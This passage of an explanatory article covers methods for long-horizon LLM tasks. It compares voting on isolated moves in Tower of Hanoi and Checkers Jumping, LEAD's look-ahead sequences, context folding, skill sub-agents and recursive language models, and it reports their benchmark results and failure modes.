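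At p = 0.99 and k = 4, this reliability takes just over four calls per move on average, and a task almost a hundred times longer would need a lead of only one more vote. But voting is practical only because each call makes a single move. Votes count only if the answers match exactly, and two long answers rarely do. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, having each call write 1,000 moves would multiply the cost of the job by roughly 23,000.

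The full run used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without thinking, with k = 3. The model made an error in roughly one answer in a thousand, and at that rate the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success. The error rate stayed about the same as the number of disks increased, which we would expect if isolation removes the effect of task length.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the Tower of Hanoi and that every prompt told the model which strategy to follow. They wanted to test whether a model can carry out a known procedure a million times, and the result provides little evidence about whether it could work out the procedure itself.

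The formula also assumes that errors are independent, so that one wrong answer doesn't make the next answer on the same step more likely to be wrong. The errors were nearly independent here. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it didn't get any step wrong both times. But in the full run, one step took 18 rounds of voting, and the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than chance would explain, particularly when the software accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. Discarding them made little difference to the average error rate, but it removed many of the cases in which several votes on the same step were wrong.

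### When most of the votes are wrong

In the invoice task, voting would fix a random misreading. But if a smudge makes 1,290 look like 1,920, most of the votes will be for the wrong amount.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in a much shorter puzzle. Checkers Jumping starts with a single row of n red checkers, an empty cell and n blue checkers, from left to right. The two colours have to swap places by sliding into the empty cell or jumping over a checker of the other colour. With 13 checkers on each side, this takes 195 moves. As in MAKER, the prompt contained a strategy that always works.

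Isolating each move generally worked better than asking a model to write as many moves as it could and then restarting it from the current board. Restarting also limits the length of the context, so this result suggests that isolation has some other benefit too. But o4-mini, an OpenAI thinking model, solved the puzzle with 11 checkers per side in 14% of runs and never with 12 or 13.

In Checkers Jumping, o4-mini almost never failed on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. In the Tower of Hanoi, its error rate was at most 8% on any move with up to 12 disks. Most of the mistakes in Checkers Jumping came from copying the board. o4-mini chose the right move, but when it wrote out the new row, it left out one checker from a long block of identical letters, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one.

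On a step where the model makes the same mistake more often than it answers correctly, voting makes the right answer less likely to win. If the model is right 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 60%, the voting formula gives the right answer a 40% chance of winning with a single vote, 23% at k = 3 and 2% at k = 10. Isolation then makes the mistake permanent, because the next call receives a board with a missing checker and has no earlier board to compare it with.

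Meyerson and colleagues anticipated that a single step with an unusually high error rate could ruin a long run. They suggest rewording the prompt between votes so that the same text doesn't trigger the same mistake each time. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggle with largely different moves, and suggest that votes from several models might also help. They also suggest numbering the checkers or the cells. Each disk in the Tower of Hanoi has its own number, which probably makes it easier to copy. Neither group tested its suggestions.

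### Looking several moves ahead

LEAD, Pushkin and Abbé's method, brings back a little context when the model seems unsure. It first collects several isolated answers for the next move, usually as many as there are checkers on each side, and accepts the move if they all agree. Otherwise, the model writes sequences of eight moves, some starting from the current board and some from the one before it. The software discards any sequence that contradicts a move already made. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote on the move in question, and the software collects sequences until one answer leads by three votes.

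The table compares LEAD with plain voting on isolated moves, which also required a lead of three.

| Model | Checkers per side | Moves | Solved with voting | Solved with LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
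| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 255 | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 288 | 0% | 60% |

With plain voting, GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the puzzle with 14 or 16 checkers per side but rarely or never with 13, 15 or 17. If errors simply accumulated with the number of steps, the 16-checker puzzle, which takes 288 moves, would be harder than the 13-checker one, which takes 195. The pattern is consistent with a few hard moves that occur only on some boards.

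LEAD works partly because correct moves in the context help the model continue correctly. When Pushkin and Abbé asked GPT-5.2 for eight moves at a time with 15 checkers per side, it got the hardest move right in 50% of the sequences that started with that move, 74% of those that started one move earlier, and all of those that started two or three moves earlier. This is the reverse of what Sinha and colleagues found with planted errors. The effect probably also explains why GPT-5.2 did better on large boards when it wrote many moves between restarts than when it made each move in isolation. It was weaker in o4-mini, whose accuracy usually fell as it wrote more moves.

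For o4-mini, combining sequences with different starting points mattered most. Without it, success with 13 checkers fell from 76% to zero. When the model wrote only as many moves as the vote required, success fell to 28%.

LEAD still fails when the first answers all contain the same mistake. If a model makes one particular mistake 95% of the time, 17 answers will all contain it in 42% of cases. For the largest puzzles given to GPT-5.2 and Qwen, Pushkin and Abbé therefore raised the number of first answers to 70, which lowers that figure to 3%. GPT-5.2 then used about 43.5 million tokens per solution, compared with 2.1 million for plain voting. An ordinary program could update the board without error and with very little computation, but Pushkin and Abbé excluded tools to test what the models can do by themselves.

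### Branches that fold away

In open-ended work, nobody can list the steps in advance, and two correct answers rarely match word for word. Agents usually split such work into larger pieces, deciding how as they go.

*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent two extra commands. "Branch" starts a subtask, and "return" ends it with a short message about the outcome. The software then removes the subtask's steps and keeps only the message. In one search, four branches reduced a record of 107,000 tokens to 6,000. A branch starts with everything in the main thread, so the agent doesn't have to explain the background, but the branch also inherits any mistakes in that thread.

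Sun and colleagues compared folding with keeping the whole history and with summarising it, using ByteDance's open model Seed-OSS-36B. The folding and summarising agents were limited to 32,000 tokens of context at once, and the full-history agent to 327,000. The scores are percentages of BrowseComp-Plus questions answered and software repairs completed.

| Method | Search, before training | Search, after training | Repairs, before training | Repairs, after training |
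|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 47.8 | 54.0 | 55.2 | 57.4 |
| Summaries | 38.6 | 52.7 | 48.8 | 55.0 |
| Folding | 42.0 | 56.7 | 49.2 | 56.4 |
| Folding, trained with extra penalties | – | 62.0 | – | 58.0 |

Before training, folding was worse than keeping the full history. The agent often did long searches in the main thread, or finished a subtask and started the next one in the same branch. Training with the extra penalties discouraged both habits, and folding then beat the full history by 8 points on the searches but by less than a point on the repairs. The folding agent also made almost twice as many tool calls, so some of the gain may come from doing more work, as with the seven methods Xia and colleagues compared.

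Training an agent to fold is complicated because its summaries determine what it sees next, as *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) points out. As the agent learns to write different summaries, its inputs change, which breaks an assumption of standard reinforcement learning. The paper's method gives summaries and other actions separate training signals to keep the process stable.

Sun and colleagues also combined up to 50 questions in one request, and the advantage of folding grew with the number of questions. But the questions were unrelated, which made this the easiest kind of task to split, so the result doesn't show that folding would help with 50 dependent subtasks.

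### Sub-agents and the cost of explaining

A sub-agent is more isolated than a branch. It starts with its own instructions and whatever the main agent sends it, and it returns only its final message to the main agent.

In September 2026, Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared two ways of using skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of job. An agent could either load a skill into its own context and follow it, or start a sub-agent to load and follow it instead. With the skills that people had written for the 64 test tasks, every model did at least as well loading them itself as using sub-agents. Most of these skills explained a subject without specifying the job's inputs and outputs.

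Piriyakulkij and colleagues then had models write new skills with a step-by-step procedure and a description of the expected input and output. Running these skills in sub-agents worked better than loading them, and the smaller models gained the most. Sub-agents also lost less accuracy than single agents when the experimenters added descriptions of useless tools. But the new skills came from successful runs on the same tasks, so the test shows how well sub-agents handle a job that another agent has already worked out.

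For strong models such as GPT-5.3 Codex and Kimi K2.6, sub-agents lowered peak context length, the largest number of tokens in any one context, on more than 80% of tasks. But total tokens rose substantially. Sub-agents need information that the main agent already has, so the same text appears in several contexts. Sub-agents also used the skills more, perhaps because single agents gave up sooner as their context filled.

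Splitting a task doesn't always use more tokens. The single invoice agent ends with a context of 124,000 tokens and processes about 5 million over the run. If eight sub-agents each took ten invoices and started with 5,000 tokens of instructions and handover notes, none of their contexts would exceed 20,000 tokens. Together they would process about 1.1 million, because no step would have to reread invoices from other batches. This works for a long, uniform job with a short handover. In the SkillsBench tasks that Piriyakulkij and colleagues used, however, each subtask was different, and the main agent had to explain it.

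Models also differ in how well they delegate, which may be why isolating subtasks helped Qwen3.5 more than GLM-4.7 in Xia and colleagues' search tests.

### Models that call themselves

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, keep even the user's input out of the context. The software stores the text as a variable in a programming environment and gives the model only its length, its opening and instructions for accessing it. The model then writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces and calls a model on each piece. The code saves the results in other variables, and only a short part of anything it prints goes back into the context. Because the calls are part of a program, a loop of a few lines can make thousands of them, whereas an ordinary agent has to write out each request to a sub-agent.

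The table gives scores for GPT-5, which handed most of the pieces to the smaller GPT-5 mini. In the search task, the answer depends on a few documents out of a thousand. In the other two, it depends on nearly every line of the input or nearly every pair of lines.

| Method | Search, 6 to 11 million tokens | Every line, 131,000 tokens | Every pair, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | input doesn't fit | 44.0 | 0.1 |
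| Compaction | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Text in a variable, no calls to models | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Calls to models | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Calls nested up to three deep | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

For searching, moving the text out of the context provides nearly all of the benefit. OpenCode, an ordinary programming agent, scored 94.0 when it had the documents in a file. Calls to models matter when every line needs reading, because without them the model had to match keywords instead. OpenCode with a file scored only 4.8 on the pairs task. The comparison is a little unfair to compaction, because the even smaller GPT-5 nano wrote the summaries, but GPT-5 with the whole text in its context did no better on the pairs task.

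Adding more levels of calls doesn't always improve results. Qwen3-Coder 480B scored 48.0 on the every-line task with one level, 26.0 with two and 32.0 with three. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model's frequent syntax errors, which can also occur in the calls it makes when there are more levels. Costs also vary widely. A typical run cost less than giving GPT-5 the whole text, but the average cost was higher because some runs were long, unsuccessful searches for an answer.

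*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu et al., 2026) gives one theoretical reason why splitting a long input can help. Accuracy falls faster and faster as the input grows, so reading two halves separately loses less accuracy than reading the whole. With a large enough input, a weaker model that reads it in pieces can beat GPT-4o reading it all at once, though the result also depends on how well the system combines the partial answers.

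### Dependent parts, poor handovers and long states

Combining the answers is hardest when the parts depend on one another. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made of interdependent subproblems. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them when it answered directly and 50.6% when it could write code and call itself. But its score dropped from 26.0% to 5.6% in maths and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. When the prompt included hints on how to divide the problems, these scores rose to 32.0% and 46.0%. With the hints, the model drew up a graph of which subproblem needed which result, then worked through it in order. Interdependent problems can therefore be split, but splitting them requires knowing which parts depend on which, and here people supplied the method for finding out. The large gains in other subjects, such as a rise from 36.6% to 93.0% in chess, may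 come as much from running code as from splitting.

Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether every important problem can be usefully split into small steps, and whether anyone could find those steps with reasonable effort. In early experiments, they had models split long multiplication problems into steps themselves and vote on the splits, with promising results. But multiplication has a known method, while an agent looking for the cause of a software bug often can't tell which facts belong together until it has found the cause.

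A well-divided task can still fail if the main agent passes on incomplete or incorrect information. If the main invoice agent sends ten invoices to a sub-agent without the 5,000-euro rule, the sub-agent will return a subtotal that includes every large invoice. The subtotal looks normal, and the main agent can't see the steps behind it. Voting among several sub-agents wouldn't help, because they would all have the same incomplete instructions. Similarly, in Pai and Xian's MD5 task, voting corrected most of the arithmetic slips but not the wrong numbers that the directing model passed on.

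The handover is easy in the Tower of Hanoi because the current position contains everything that matters about the past. The same is true of the running total. The supplier list grows with the number of suppliers, but it still fits in a short message. No short handover is enough for finding invoices that charge for the same delivery, but a program can keep all 80 invoices and give each pair to a fresh context, which takes 3,160 comparisons. This works because the programmer knows that comparing pairs will find the duplicate charges. An agent tracking down a software fault has no such rule for what to hand over.
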